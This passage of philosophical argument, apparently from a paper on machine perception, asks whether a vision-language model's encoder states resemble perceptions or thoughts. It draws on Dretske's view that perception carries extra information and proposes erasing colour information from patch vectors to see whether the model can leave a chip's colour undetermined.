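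Step 4 would still face Speaks's objection, since the twelve squiggles might be twelve contents of an ordinary kind. A better argument might start from Dretske's idea that perception always carries extra information. Someone can think that there is a chip on the table without specifying its colour, but a colour photograph of the chip has to show it as having some colour. If an encoder's states are like the photograph in this respect, they differ from thoughts in more than the amount of information they carry.

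To test this, researchers could erase the information about colour from the patch vectors for one chip and ask the model about the chip's colour and shape. If the model got the shape right and said it couldn't tell the colour, that would show that its visual states can leave colour open, as a thought can. If it kept naming a definite colour, or could no longer report the shape, that would suggest that its visual states represent the two properties only together. The researchers would have to erase the colour in several ways, because a crude method might replace red with grey, and then the model would be right to report a grey chip.
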